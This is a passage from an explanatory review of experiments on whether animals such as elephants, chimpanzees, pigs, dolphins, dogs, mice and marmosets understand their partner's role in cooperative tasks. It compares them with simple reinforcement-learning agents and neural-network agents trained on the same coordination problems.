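An elephant that had learned to pull only when the rope went taut would also have waited. Duguid and Melis count it against this explanation that some elephants left the apparatus before their partners did. An animal waiting for tension should have stayed as long as its partner was there. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because an animal may also give up when a familiar cue fails to come.

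The keas failed a version of the same test. Each bird could open one of two clear plastic doors. The platforms behind them were identical, except that on one the partner's rope was coiled out of reach. A bird that guessed would choose the workable platform in 10 of 20 trials on average. Three keas chose it 9, 9 and 10 times, and the fourth chose it 14 times, which is not reliably better than guessing.

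Heaney and colleagues offer two explanations for this. The keas may have known that they needed a partner without knowing that the partner had to pull the rope. Or they may have known this but been unable to see that a coiled rope was out of the partner's reach, since birds generally find it hard to judge whether a string is connected to something. The kea test was also more demanding than the elephant test, because a kea had to compare two platforms before its partner came in, while an elephant only had to refrain from pulling.

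Blocking an animal's view of its partner tests whether it relies on seeing what the partner does. De Waal's group replaced the mesh between two capuchin monkeys with an opaque barrier. Through a small hole, each monkey could see that the other was there but could not follow its actions, and their success dropped sharply. So the capuchins had not been pulling merely because they had company. They may have been timing their pulls to fit the partner's, or the sight of the partner pulling may have prompted them to pull. Researchers have also counted how often capuchins glance at each other, but a monkey may look at its neighbour only to check how close the neighbour is to the food.

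Another check is whether an animal pulls less when alone. Cronin, Kurian and Snowdon tested eight cottontop tamarins, small monkeys that rear their young cooperatively, on a clear box that dropped food only when two animals pulled handles on opposite sides. Each monkey had first been trained to work a handle alone. Pairs succeeded in 96% of trials, and the tamarins pulled less when alone than with a partner. The researchers concluded that tamarins understand cooperation well.

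That conclusion seems too strong. The paired monkeys may have pulled more because they had company, and a lone tamarin may have slowed down because pulling no longer brought it food. Duguid and Melis classify such results as social influence until there is more direct evidence that the animals are trying to coordinate.

### Fetching a partner

Recruitment tests avoid part of this difficulty. The partner is absent when the animal decides, so the partner's arrival can't be the cue.

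Chimpanzees sought a partner's help before researchers designed tests of whether animals know they need a partner, as when Bimba pushed Bula's hand towards the rope. In one of Chalmeau's experiments with paired handles, a dominant male called Alfred took over the apparatus. He learned to wait for a young female, Amandine, to come and pull one handle before he pulled the other. Increasingly, he caught her and brought her to the machine. Alfred clearly treated Amandine as necessary, although he could have learned from many rewarded trials that fruit arrived when she was near.

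Melis, Hare and Tomasello tested recruitment in a controlled experiment, published in *Science* in 2006. Their chimpanzees had already learned to wait up to 30 seconds for a partner in the loose-string task. Each chimpanzee now entered the test room alone, with the partner behind a door that only the subject could unlock. In some trials the rope ends were too far apart for one animal to pull both, and in others they were close enough. The chimpanzees opened the door more often when they needed help, and seven of the nine showed this pattern individually. In a follow-up they could choose between two partners, one of whom was much better at the task, and they quickly came to recruit the better one.

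The chimpanzees' use of the door is the strongest part of this evidence. Pulling the rope too early would have ruined the trial, so a chimpanzee that needed help had to leave the rope alone and open the door first. The choice of partner is weaker evidence, because a chimpanzee would also come to prefer a companion if it had simply eaten more often in that companion's company.

Practice also helped the chimpanzees. They had first learned to open the door with nobody behind it. Partway through the experiment, the researchers added a phase in which opening the door let a partner in, and the chimpanzees did better afterwards. *Wolves and dogs recruit human partners in the cooperative string-pulling task* (Range, Kassis and colleagues, 2019) notes that the 2006 paper does not describe how the chimpanzees decided, so it is unclear whether they judged the rope by eye or tried it first.

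Coral trout, which chase prey in open water, also recruit partners. They approach moray eels, which can follow prey into crevices, and shimmy. In an experiment modelled on the chimpanzee study, Vail and colleagues gave trout access to model eels. The trout recruited an eel when they couldn't reach the prey themselves, and they learned to prefer the more reliable of two. Shimmying is part of a trout's normal behaviour, whereas the chimpanzees had to work out that opening a door could help them solve a rope problem. The trout's success is therefore weaker evidence that they understand why they need help, since useful recruitment need not involve much thought.

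Range and colleagues ran a delay test and a recruitment test on wolves and mixed-breed dogs near Vienna, with familiar human trainers as partners. In the delay test, the trainer set off 10 seconds after the animal. The 17 animals succeeded in 88% of trials, and 15 of them succeeded in at least 10 of 12. However, dogs like to stay close to people, so a dog might have waited just for company.

For the recruitment test, the researchers taught 15 of the animals to open the trainer's door by stepping on a star-shaped board. There were two boards, and only the one beside the trainer worked. The door was 25 metres from the food. Each animal could pull the food in alone in some trials and needed the trainer in others.

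After visiting the food table, the animals went back and stepped on the correct board in 142 trials when they needed help and in only one trial when they didn't. Thirteen of the 15 animals individually made this distinction. However, they recruited the trainer in only 52% of the joint trials in which they had first gone to the table. When the researchers put the board close to the table, recruitment rose to 70%, compared with 58% in the last session with the longer walk. The effort of walking away from food therefore at least partly explains the low scores.

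Joint and solo trials also differed in another way that might have helped the animals. Before a joint trial, the experimenter waved two pieces of sausage and called both the animal and the trainer. Before a solo trial, she waved one piece and called only the animal. But the animals didn't seem to use this, because in 71% of all trials they went to the table first. There they usually looked at the rope and pulled it a little. If it gave way, they might fetch the trainer, and if it moved the tray, they kept pulling.

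Range and colleagues think this shows at least a basic grasp of when a partner is needed, but they accept that the animals may have combined several trained habits. The animals were trained extensively, and all but one had extra sessions to remind them that stepping on the board would bring a person.

### The pigs that always opened the door

McGetrick, Brosche and colleagues (2025), in *Pigs solve a cooperative task without showing a clear understanding*, tested recruitment with stricter controls. In their joint task, a long log lay across the inside of a box, with pieces of apple behind it. Two pigs had to lift the log with their snouts at the same time until it locked in place. A second box held two short logs, each of which one pig could lift alone. Its front was a different colour to help the pigs tell the boxes apart.

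The researchers began with 36 farm pigs, about four weeks old. Over 12 days the pigs had 15 minutes a day with each box, and they worked out the lifting for themselves. They then had five days to learn to open a small door between two pens by lifting a latch. By the test, each pig had lifted the long log with a partner between 17 and 424 times (median 132).

In the test, a pig entered one pen with a box in it. Through gaps in the wall it could see into the next pen, where its partner might be waiting. It had five minutes and could open the door at any time. Twenty-nine pigs went through five conditions on different days:

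- **Partner needed and available.** The long log was down with apple behind it, and the partner was next door.
- **Partner needed but absent.** The box was the same, but the next pen was empty.
- **Partner not needed.** The box with two short logs replaced the joint box.
- **Food freely available.** The long log was already up, with apple in the bowls.
- **Nothing to get.** The long log was up and the bowls were empty.

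The pigs opened the door in every condition, as the researchers expected of curious young pigs given five minutes. On an average test day, about 93% of them opened it. The test therefore relied on speed. A pig that knew it needed help should have opened the door soonest when help was both necessary and available.

The pigs showed no such pattern. With the long log down, they opened the door about as quickly when the next pen was empty as when their partner was in it. They were slower with the two short logs. At any given moment, a pig that had not yet opened the door was less than half as likely to do so at that box as at the joint box.

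This may not show understanding, because a pig could lift a short log and stop to eat, which would have delayed it in reaching the door. The difference disappeared when the researchers measured the time from the moment the pig last left the box. In the one condition where the partner could help, the pigs also did not hurry back to the box after opening the door.

McGetrick and colleagues then wondered whether the boxes' unfamiliar location had put the pigs off. They gave the pigs three days of practice in the test pen and repeated two of the conditions. The pigs now succeeded together sooner. Those that had lifted the long log more often also tended to open the door sooner when the long log was there, but not when the short logs were. This is consistent with the pigs understanding the task, but the other measures did not support that, and the second round lacked the controls with an empty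 pen or a raised log.

The results don't prove that pigs can't understand that they need a partner. The pigs were very young and may have lost interest in food they couldn't reach. The log was hidden inside the box, so a lifting pig probably could not see what its partner was doing. The pigs may also not have understood what opening the door would achieve, although they used the real latch more than two dummy ones. Still, the typical pig had lifted the log more than a hundred times with one companion or another, and the pigs did not recruit a partner selectively. This is good evidence that animals can succeed together without knowing the partner's role.

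An earlier delay test with Kune Kune pigs was less informative. When the partner was 10 or 30 seconds late, the pigs tried to lift the log without waiting. But a failed attempt did no harm, because the log fell back, so even a pig that understood the task had little reason to wait.

### Acting at the same moment

In the loose-string task, the partners' timing does not have to be very exact, because a partner that arrives soon after the first pull can still catch its end of the rope. Jaakkola, Guarino and colleagues (2018) required much closer timing in *Bottlenose dolphins can understand their partner's role in a cooperative task*. Two pairs of dolphins in Florida had to swim about 11 metres across a lagoon and press two underwater buttons, 2.6 metres apart, within one second of each other. Only the first press of each button counted, so a dolphin could not succeed by pressing repeatedly.

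Trainers taught each dolphin to press a button on a hand signal, and then taught the pairs to press together. Next they sent one dolphin ahead of the other, at first by a second or two and eventually by 20 seconds. In the final test, the delays ranged from 1 to 20 seconds in random order. Each of the four dolphins set off first in 20 trials, and they succeeded in 18, 19, 19 and 20 of these. The average gap between the two presses was 0.37 seconds.

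In early successes, the dolphin that set off second raced to catch up, but later it swam more slowly while the first dolphin waited. The dolphin that set off first also became less likely to press first, until it did so only about half the time. If one dolphin had just been reacting to the other's press, it should have pressed second almost every time. Jaakkola and colleagues conclude that the pair were acting jointly.

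*Cooperation in bottlenose dolphins*, a study of dolphins pulling ropes, sets out a scale with four levels. An animal may recognise that another is present, recognise a particular action of the other's, adjust its own actions to the other's in time or space, or make that adjustment because it understands the other's role. The button experiment is strong evidence that dolphins reach the third level but weaker evidence that they reach the fourth, because a dolphin could learn to time its press by watching the other swim up, without knowing why the other had to press. The dolphins' normal training also included diving together on request, so they had practised moving in pairs.

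*Dogs take into account the actions of a human partner* (Martínez, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this test with pet dogs and their owners. The researchers taught 21 dogs to press a button within two seconds of their owner, who sat behind a wire fence. The owner wore sunglasses and pressed silently, and a short curtain hid the owner's face but not the hands. The researchers then delayed one element at a time by 3, 6 or 9 seconds.

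The dogs succeeded in 54% of trials when the owner's button appeared late, 57% when the owner walked up late, and 49% when the owner sat ready at the button but pressed late. In the last case the dogs could not use the owner's presence or the button as a cue, so they had to watch for the press itself or the movement leading to it. When a full curtain hid the owner, they succeeded in 6.5% of trials, and only eight of 19 dogs pressed on their first such trial.

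The dogs were therefore attending to what their owners did. But 15 of them usually pressed after the owner, and the two-second window allowed a dog to succeed by quickly copying the owner's movement. The dolphins pressed closer together in time and in varying order, so copying is a much less likely explanation for their success.

### Does training explain the waiting?

The main objection to the delay results is that experimenters taught the animals to wait. Range and colleagues point out that chimpanzees, elephants, dolphins and keas all faced delays that gradually lengthened, a procedure that resembles shaping more than a test of understanding. The rooks, grey parrots, ravens and pet dogs that failed faced fixed delays, often of 10 to 15 seconds. The apparent difference between species may partly reflect how experimenters trained them.

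A 2015 study by Massen's group, *Tolerance and reward equity predict cooperation in ravens (Corvus corax)*, mixed a few control trials into sessions of ordinary joint pulling. Each bird had two delay trials and two trials alone in a session of 24, and the ravens did not learn to wait. In 2016 Asakawa-Haas and colleagues, working with Massen, reported that ravens could wait after many more trials. Both results could hold if ravens learn to wait through experience with the task. The extra trials may have taught them only to wait for the other bird, not that they need a partner.

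Two teams also got very different results from keas. *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, a review, gives a success rate of 18.9% for the birds tested by Schwing and colleagues and more than 83% for Heaney's. Schwing's keas had learned the task with a human who always held the other end of the rope and pulled with them, so they never had to pay attention to a partner's timing. Heaney's keas had learned alone that both ends must move together. A later study by Schwing's team suggested that this difference in early training probably explains much of the gap.

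Heaney and colleagues ran an extra test to check whether their kea had simply learned to pull only when a partner was present. Each bird received, in mixed order, a platform that it could pull in alone and one that needed its partner, who was always a little late. A bird following that rule would wait for its partner even at the solo platform. One kea acted correctly in all 20 trials and the others in 14 or 15, so they were not following the rule.

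The birds could still have followed a slightly longer rule, which was to pull if both rope ends were in reach and otherwise wait for company. Their previous training had rewarded both responses, so Duguid and Melis consider the test hard to interpret. Heaney's team replies that the bird with the least practice in telling the platforms apart did best. This is some evidence against slow learning, but it comes from only four birds.

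The table sets out how much practice lay behind each result.

| Species | Control | Result | Training beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | Partner late, up to 45 seconds | Waited | Delay lengthened step by step |
| Elephants | Partner's rope out of reach | Held back from pulling | The delay test |
| Keas | Partner late, up to 65 seconds | 75–92% success per bird | 45–124 trials with lengthening delays |
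| Keas | Partner's rope out of reach | No better than guessing | Practice in opening doors |
| Rooks | Partner late | None waited | No lengthening delays |
| Grey parrots | Partner late | One of three waited | No lengthening delays |
| Otters, two species | Partner late | Success fell steeply | Joint trials without a delay |
| Ravens | Partner late | Failed in 2015, waited in 2016 | Many more trials in the later study |
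| Capuchins | View of partner blocked | Success fell sharply | Practice with the tray |
| Tamarins | No partner | Pulled less | Shaped to work a handle alone |
| Chimpanzees | Could let a partner in | Seven of nine did so mainly when needed | Delay training and practice with the door |
| Wolves and dogs | Human partner 10 seconds late | 88% success | Long experience with the apparatus |
| Wolves and dogs | Could let a human partner in | 13 of 15 did so more when needed | Taught to open the door, with reminders |
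| Pigs | Could let a partner in | Opened the door in every condition | 12 days of lifting and 5 of door opening |
| Dolphins | Late partner, presses within 1 second | 90–100% success | Delay lengthened step by step |
| Pet dogs | Owner's press late | About half of trials | About 470 joint trials on average |

No species in the table passed a control without relevant practice. That alone doesn't show that the animals lacked understanding, because people also need practice before they understand a new machine. Success in a new kind of test that the training could not have covered would be better evidence of understanding. The test with the chimpanzees and the door comes closest to this.

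*Pet dogs prefer to work alone* includes hyenas among the animals that have shown they can wait for a partner. In the hyena experiment, though, a lone pull did not put the other rope out of reach, so the hyenas could try again and never had to wait.

### Does failure show a lack of understanding?

Conversely, an animal may know that it needs a partner and still pull without one. Schmelz and colleagues could not tell whether their otters misunderstood the task or could not resist pulling the rope. They tested the otters in groups, where competition may have made each animal hurry. In the rook test, the joint platform held twice as much food, so a rook that chose it when alone may have been unable to resist the larger meal.

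Martínez and colleagues tested whether dogs with poor self-control were more likely to press their buttons too early. They asked owners to fill in a questionnaire about their dogs' impulsiveness, and counted each dog's mistakes in a test where it had to walk round a transparent box to reach a sausage through the open side. Neither score predicted early presses. Other researchers had also found no link between self-control and cooperative success in wolves and chimpanzees.

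This weakens the self-control explanation only slightly. The dogs' two scores did not correlate, so at least one of them probably failed to measure the kind of restraint that the button task required. An earlier experiment with pet dogs suggests that the length of the wait matters. Those dogs waited for another dog that was on average 2.2 seconds late, but not for a human who was 15.6 seconds late. Even for the other dog, only two of the seven waited more than 2 seconds.

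Success in a recruitment test is harder to explain as a response to the cue of a partner's arrival, but the test requires more self-control because the animal must leave visible food. Failure is therefore weak evidence that an animal does not know it needs a partner, unless it has shown elsewhere that it can leave food behind.

### Knowing what the partner has to do

Duguid and Melis conclude, partly from tests in which a chimpanzee had to help its partner do its share, that chimpanzees meet their standard for active coordination. They conclude that most other species, on present evidence, do not go beyond social influence. Both specialise in chimpanzees, and they acknowledge that researchers have tested chimpanzees in far more ways than any other animal.

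In a 2013 experiment by Melis and Tomasello, two chimpanzees had to perform different actions on a box, each requiring a different tool, to get food for both. The experimenters gave both tools to one of them. The chimpanzees had never practised passing tools to each other, yet ten of the twelve handed one over, and once they had done so, they did it in every trial. They also chose the tool the partner needed.

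A chimpanzee could have given its partner the correct tool by keeping the one it needed and handing over the other. But some chimpanzees finished their own part before handing anything over, and they still chose the correct tool when they no longer needed either one. This suggests that they knew something about the partner's job, though a test with more than two tools would be more convincing. This is weak evidence of generosity, because both animals got food from the box, so even a selfish chimpanzee had good reason to give its partner the right tool.

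In 2019 the same researchers hid both tools in one of two boxes. One chimpanzee could see which box held them, but only its partner could open the boxes. The first chimpanzee learned to stand near the right box while handing over the key. The partner opened that box, took out both tools and gave one to the first chimpanzee, and the two then worked together to get grapes. In a comparable experiment in 1962, rhesus monkeys had not learned to use a partner's position to find hidden food after 480 trials, but did after many more.

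Chimpanzees do worse when they have to swap roles. If an animal has a clear idea of its partner's part, it should learn that part faster after working alongside the partner. Children benefit from this experience from about three and a half years old, but chimpanzees seem to gain little from it. This may be because chimpanzees attend more to the results of another's actions than to the actions themselves. If so, a chimpanzee could know that its partner has to make the other end of a machine move, but not have noticed how the partner does it.

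## How do animals and artificial agents learn to coordinate?

Animals in cooperative tests learn from their successes, but at first they rarely succeed. Suppose two animals face a loose-string task, each independently pulls with probability 0.1 in any given second, and the first lone pull ends the trial. In any second, the chance that both pull is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that at least one pulls is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The trial ends in the first second in which either animal pulls, so its chance of success is 0.01/0.19, or about 5%.

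Failure can also make later success less likely. If each animal pulls with probability *p* per second, a trial succeeds with probability *p*/(2 − *p*). Animals that lose interest and pull in only one second out of fifty succeed in about 1% of trials, which gives them even less reason to pull. A pair can drift this way into the stable outcome where neither touches the rope.

Shaping avoids this problem. Most experimenters first train each animal alone, because practice makes it pull more often. *A new paradigm of learned cooperation reveals extensive social coordination*, for example, describes mice that learned to press a lever for water on their own before they had to press together. Experimenters can also allow a longer delay between the two animals' pulls at first, then shorten it once the animals succeed often. In the example above, giving the second animal three more seconds to pull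 after the first raises the rate of success by chance from 5% to 31% of trials.

### A learner that waits for its partner

A very simple learner can master a delay condition. It stores four numbers: the value of pulling and the value of waiting when its partner is present, and the same two values when its partner is absent. It usually takes the action with the higher value but occasionally tries the other. After each action it updates that action's value:

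new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value available next − old value)

Shukla, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Cooperative Behavior Assay in Rats Reveals Distinct Social Coordination Strategies*, used Q-learning to simulate a joint foraging task for rats. In Q-learning, the learning rate, α, sets how far an action's estimated value moves towards the latest result, and the discount, γ, makes later rewards count for less.

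Let α be 0.5, γ be 0.9, and the food be worth 1. The learner has practised alone, so it values pulling at 1 and waiting at 0, whether or not a partner is there. It then enters a test in which its partner arrives one second late and pulls immediately.

On the first trial the learner pulls alone, loses the rope and gets nothing, so the value of pulling without a partner falls from 1 to 0.5. Two more early pulls reduce it to 0.25 and then 0.125. Waiting still has a value of 0, so a learner that never experimented would keep pulling forever. Eventually this learner tries waiting. It gets no food, but its partner arrives, and pulling beside a partner is worth 1. The value of waiting rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0) = 0.45. This is more than 0.125, so the learner now usually waits when it is alone.

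| Stage | Pull, partner absent | Wait, partner absent | Pull, partner present | Wait, partner present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After solo practice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After three early pulls | 0.125 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After the first wait | 0.125 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| After two more waits | 0.125 | 0.79 | 1 | 0 |
| In the long run | near 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The example also explains why experimenters lengthen delays in steps. If the learner still has a 10% chance of pulling at random each second, it will wait through a one-second delay 90% of the time but a 20-second delay only about 12% of the time. It can't learn that waiting leads to a reward unless it waits through the whole delay.

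This learner waits reliably without understanding what its partner does. It would learn the same four values if the partner were replaced by a lamp that lit up whenever a motor was about to pull the other end. If the partner arrived but its rope lay coiled out of reach, the learner would pull at once and fail, whereas elephants held back in that test. The learner could learn to hold back too if it stored separate values for a coiled rope and failed a few more times, so an animal's first few trials with a new obstacle are more informative than its later ones. The learner also ignores its partner's food, so its *w*, as defined earlier, is 0.

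### Mice that must poke together

In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave mice and artificial agents nearly the same coordination problem. Two thirsty mice ran side by side in a chamber, separated by a transparent, perforated divider. Each had a nose-poke port at one end of its compartment and a water port at the other. Each mouse first learned alone to poke for water. After that, both mice got water if they poked within a set time of each other, and otherwise neither did.

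The time window was 3 seconds for the first five daily sessions, 1.5 seconds for the next ten and 0.75 seconds for the last fifteen. A sound marked each success in the first two stages but not in the last.

Two active mice will sometimes poke together by chance. To estimate how often, the researchers kept one mouse's record unchanged and shuffled the order of its partner's stretches of behaviour a thousand times. After training, 76% of the 38 pairs did better than this chance level, 12 of them by more than four standard deviations. The other pairs did no better than chance after 30 days of joint training.

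Jiang and colleagues ran three controls because the mice could have beaten chance through something simpler than coordination, such as one mouse copying the other. In the first, they swapped the transparent divider for an opaque one partway through a session. The ten trained pairs made fewer joint pokes and more lone ones while it was in place than before or afterwards. The mice could probably still hear and smell each other, but this wasn't enough for them to time their pokes as closely.

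In the second control, ten other pairs spent 30 sessions side by side, with each mouse earning water for its own pokes. Their pokes coincided no more often than expected by chance. Being near another mouse, being thirsty and having a similar daily routine are therefore not enough to produce coordination.

In the third control, which the researchers call unilateral cooperation, only one mouse depended on the other. The first mouse got water whenever it poked, while the second had to poke within 0.75 seconds of the first. The second mouse did no better than chance. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence against copying, because a mouse that copied its neighbour could have earned water here. The result also suggests that success in the main task took effort from both mice. The first mouse had no reason to wait in this control, and the second had little time to catch up with a neighbour that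 poked as soon as it arrived.

Video of the main task showed that the mice learned to wait near the port, without poking, until their partner arrived. They also put their noses together at the divider just before they poked, and the time they spent doing this rose by 159% over training. Early in training they faced each other squarely. Later they stood at an angle of about 120 degrees, partly turned towards the ports, so that they could stay in contact and still poke quickly. The four-number learner also learns to wait, but it doesn't develop anything like this change in angle.

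In another test, one mouse in a trained pair drank freely for more than an hour before the session. It then poked much less, so neither mouse could earn much water. Crawford's chimpanzee Bula had also lost interest in the reward, but she pulled when her hungry partner prodded her. The sated mouse's behaviour suggests that its partner's thirst was not enough to keep it working, but this is weak evidence of selfishness because the mouse may not have known that its partner's water depended on its own poking.

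### What the mouse brain recordings add

Jiang and colleagues also recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex, an area near the front of the brain that earlier work had linked to reward, pain and social behaviour. They made its neurons produce a protein that glows when a cell is active, then imaged 12,798 neurons in 34 mice through miniature microscopes mounted on the animals' heads.

Some neurons responded when a joint poke succeeded, and others responded when a mouse poked alone. A largely separate set responded when mice poked behind the opaque divider. The movement was much the same in each case, so the activity reflected more than the movement itself.

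Many neurons tracked how far the partner was from its port. With the opaque divider, the share of these neurons fell by 76%, compared with 23% for neurons that tracked the mouse's own position. Mice with a larger share of partner-tracking neurons cooperated better, although this explained only about 18% of the variation between animals. The share of neurons tracking the mouse's own position was unrelated to success.

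To test whether the mice needed this brain area, the researchers first silenced it in 18 pairs with a drug that acts on an engineered receptor in the neurons. The mice made fewer joint pokes and spent less time waiting and touching noses, but poked alone as often as before. In separate tests, the drug did not reduce their movement or their interest in other mice. In another ten mice, the researchers used light to silence the neurons for one second at a time. Silencing them just before a joint poke reduced success, but silencing them just after one had no effect on the next trial.

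The timing is strong evidence that mice use the area when they decide whether to poke. It doesn't show that they use the partner-tracking neurons specifically, because both methods silenced many kinds of neurons at once. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this has not been tested.

### Agents in the same task

In the artificial version, a barrier divided an eight-by-eight grid into two halves. Each half held one agent, which could move up, down, left or right, or stay still. It "poked" by stepping onto one square and "drank" by stepping onto another. Both squares moved at random after every success, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a route. Each agent received the positions of both agents, both poke squares and its own water square.

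Each agent had its own neural network of 256 units, which passed information from one step to the next. The two networks shared no settings, and the researchers updated them separately, so that each agent learned to maximise its own reward. In the first phase an agent earned points by poking and drinking alone. In the second, the agents had to poke within two steps of each other, and the reward was:

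reward = 4 × joint successes − 0.5 × lone pokes − 0.1 × steps taken

The agents' penalty for a lone poke was equal to that for five ordinary steps, which gave them a direct incentive to wait. Mice that poked alone lost only time and effort. The agents also had far more practice, with 16 million steps in each phase (4,000 rounds of 4,000 steps), while the mice had 15 hours of joint training.

The agents learned to coordinate: if one was closer to its poke square than its partner was, it paused or stepped back until the distances were more alike. Agents that did this more also scored higher. When the researchers removed the partner's position from a trained agent's input, joint successes fell sharply, but the same change did not affect agents that worked alone. Agents that never received the partner's position learned to poke and drink for themselves but not to cooperate.

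A second output of each network estimated the reward still to come. In agents trained to cooperate, this estimate rose when the partner poked, if the agent was within a step or two of its own poke square. It stayed flat in agents trained to work alone. The table above shows the same pattern, where a partner's presence raises the value of pulling because food has followed pulls made with a partner there.

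Researchers can switch off chosen units in an artificial network more selectively than they could switch off neurons in the mice. Jiang and colleagues identified some units that were most active when the agent was near its poke square and its partner was far away, and others that were most active when both were close. Removing the first group made agents poke alone more often, while removing the second reduced the total number of pokes by 73%. Removing the same number of other units at random had little effect.

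They also trained pairs in which one agent received random rewards regardless of what it did. The other agent learned to poke, but the two never learned to coordinate. This resembles the result with the sated mouse, since in both cases one partner had nothing to gain from the joint act.

### Rats that follow and rats that move together

Shukla and colleagues asked how coordination within pairs of rats changes with practice. They set two W-shaped mazes opposite each other with a transparent divider between them. Each maze had three arms, each ending in a milk well. The rats got milk only if they poked their noses into matching wells at the same time. Beforehand, the rats learned individually to run along a straight track and hold their noses in a well, then practised in pairs on parallel tracks.

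In the first phase, every match brought milk, so a pair could shuttle between the same two arms. In the second, only about half the matches did. After each reward, the next was in one of the other two arms, chosen at random, and the rats had to search for it together. Their best strategy was to visit all three arms in a repeating order, either 1-2-3 or 1-3-2.

The rats used two strategies to coordinate. In the reactive strategy, one rat moved first and the other looked across and followed. In the predictive strategy, which was faster, both set off at almost the same time and arrived together. Ordinary rats used both, and late in training their success depended less on looking at each other. Rats without the gene *Fmr1*, which are used to model the inherited condition Fragile X syndrome, matched less often and relied more on following. Each rat led in roughly half of the matches.

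Shukla and colleagues think that ordinary rats build an internal model of what their partner will do. Both rats got their milk at the same moment, so a simpler possible explanation is that they finished drinking together and ran the same learned circuit without predicting anything about each other. In a control task, single rats learned these circuits when a computer decided which arm would be rewarded, so a rat doesn't need a partner to learn one.

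Three pairs of ordinary rats and three pairs without *Fmr1* all did worse when an opaque barrier kept them from seeing each other, with white noise covering any sounds. This counts against pure habit, because two rats running a fixed circuit should have managed nearly as well without seeing each other. But they might have run by habit and looked across only after a mismatch, to get back in step. This would explain both the synchrony and the effect of the barrier, and it requires less of the rats than modeling their partner's plans.

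Shukla and colleagues simulated rats using Q-learning agents, comparing those that knew their partner's position with those that did not and with agents that chose at random. Agents that knew their partner's position reached about 70% of the best possible performance in the second phase. Those that did not know it did even worse than the random agents, perhaps because they settled into routes that did not match. In each step, however, one agent moved first and the other saw where it had gone before choosing. Because an agent could succeed by following its partner, the simulation explains the reactive strategy better than the predictive one.

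### Marmosets, levers and evidence about a partner

Monkeys can pull in a baited platform by rope only a few times a day, which yields too little data for a study of the brain. A team at Yale therefore replaced the rope with two levers for marmosets, small monkeys that live in close family groups. A motor resets each lever after a pull, and a pump delivers diluted marshmallow fluff. The team shortened the time allowed between the two pulls from 3 seconds to 1, much as Jiang and colleagues did with mice. The pairs then made nearly 150 attempts in a 20-minute session.

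Marmosets would work alone for a reward of 0.1 millilitres per pull, but they did not work together steadily until the team raised it to 0.2. About half of their pulls led to joint success, so they again averaged about 0.1 millilitres per pull. Joint work may need a larger reward simply because it fails more often.

Meisner, Shi and colleagues reported in *Diverse and Flexible Strategies Enable Successful Cooperation in Marmoset Dyads* (2025) that the marmosets coordinated less well when they couldn't see each other, and also when a lever that moved by itself replaced the partner. The four-number learner would treat a partner and a reliable machine alike, so the marmosets were probably using more than a signal that the other lever was about to move. They may also just have found the machine harder to read.

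In later work the team recorded single neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, another area near the front of the brain. Shi, Meisner and colleagues explain the marmosets' choices in *Canonical decision computations underlie behavioral and neural signatures of cooperation in primates*. In their model, a marmoset accumulates evidence while it looks at its partner and takes in the partner's changing movements, and it pulls when the total reaches a threshold. This replaces the learner's distinction between a present and an absent partner with a graded estimate of whether the partner is ready.

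The Transmitter's *Cooperating marmosets extend decision-making model of the brain* reports that activity in the area built up faster when the evidence about the partner was strong, and peaked just before the pull. In the article, the neurobiologist Peggy Mason, who was not involved in the study, points out that this is only a correlation. Nobody had yet silenced or stimulated the area during the task, so the activity might drive the decision or just reflect it.

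### Working back from behaviour to values

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to the rewards or values that would make it sensible. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and learns behaviour from them. A 2025 preprint, *Asymmetric Social Representations in the Prefrontal Cortex for Cooperative Behavior*, applies a multi-agent version of the inverse method to pairs of mice that foraged together. The researchers inferred hidden values that guided the animals' choices, and could read these values from activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. Part of the activity formed a map of the partner's position relative to the mouse, weighted by how valuable it was to have the partner there.

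These mice settled into stable leader and follower roles, which predicted how fast a pair learned. Disrupting the prefrontal area, particularly in followers, impaired cooperation. *Asymmetric prefrontal representations for leader–follower dynamics* (2026), published in *Nature* in August, reports the same roles and the same kind of map. Shukla's rats, by contrast, kept swapping the lead. Both the species and the tasks differ, so it is unclear which explains the contrast.

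Inferred values can't show why a mouse cares where its partner is, because different sets of values can produce the same behaviour. A high value on having the partner nearby may mean only that food tends to follow.

### What the likeness between mice and agents supports

In UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*, Weizhe Hong, senior author on the work by Jiang and colleagues, said the parallels suggest "fundamental computational principles" common to biological and artificial intelligence. The agents learned to wait even though each was trained to maximise only its own reward. Coordination of this kind therefore doesn't require an altruistic motive, and a mouse waiting at the port is not evidence of one.

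This doesn't show that the mice were selfish, since a joint reward would also give a caring mouse a reason to wait. The experiment with the sated mouse comes closer to testing this, because the partners' interests differed, but it has the weakness already mentioned.

The similarity in neural activity is not very surprising, because an agent can't wait for its partner unless something in its network varies with the partner's position. Jiang and colleagues gave each agent that position as an input and rewarded behaviour that depended on it, so any successful network had to carry the information. The brain of any mouse that times its pokes by watching its neighbour must carry it too. Finding partner-tracking cells in the mice and partner-tracking units in the agents confirms that both solved the problem, but is only weak evidence that they solved it in the same way.

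The network had separate groups of units for holding back and for going ahead, and removing each group caused a different kind of error. This separation is more interesting, because the same units could have done both jobs. The mouse experiments have no matching result, since the silencing affected many kinds of neuron at once.

Ideas from the mouse brain may still help engineers. *Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation on the same task, describes agents with two attention mechanisms, inspired by the brain's separate processing of information about self and partner. One mechanism came to focus on the partner and the other on the surroundings, and these agents coped better with unfamiliar social situations than agents with a single mechanism. This is a good reason to borrow the design, but it isn't evidence that mice understand their partners.

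Similar activity is also poor evidence of similar understanding because even the four-number learner has an internal state that changes with its partner's presence. Removing that state would ruin its performance, yet nobody would credit it with a notion of cooperation. To test whether mice have one, an experimenter could block a trained mouse's partner from its port but leave the partner in plain view. A mouse that knew why it needed its partner should stop waiting for a joint poke from the first such trial. One that had only learned that water follows when its neighbour comes close should poke as usual until it had failed enough times to give up.

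## Why do some pairs and species cooperate better than others?

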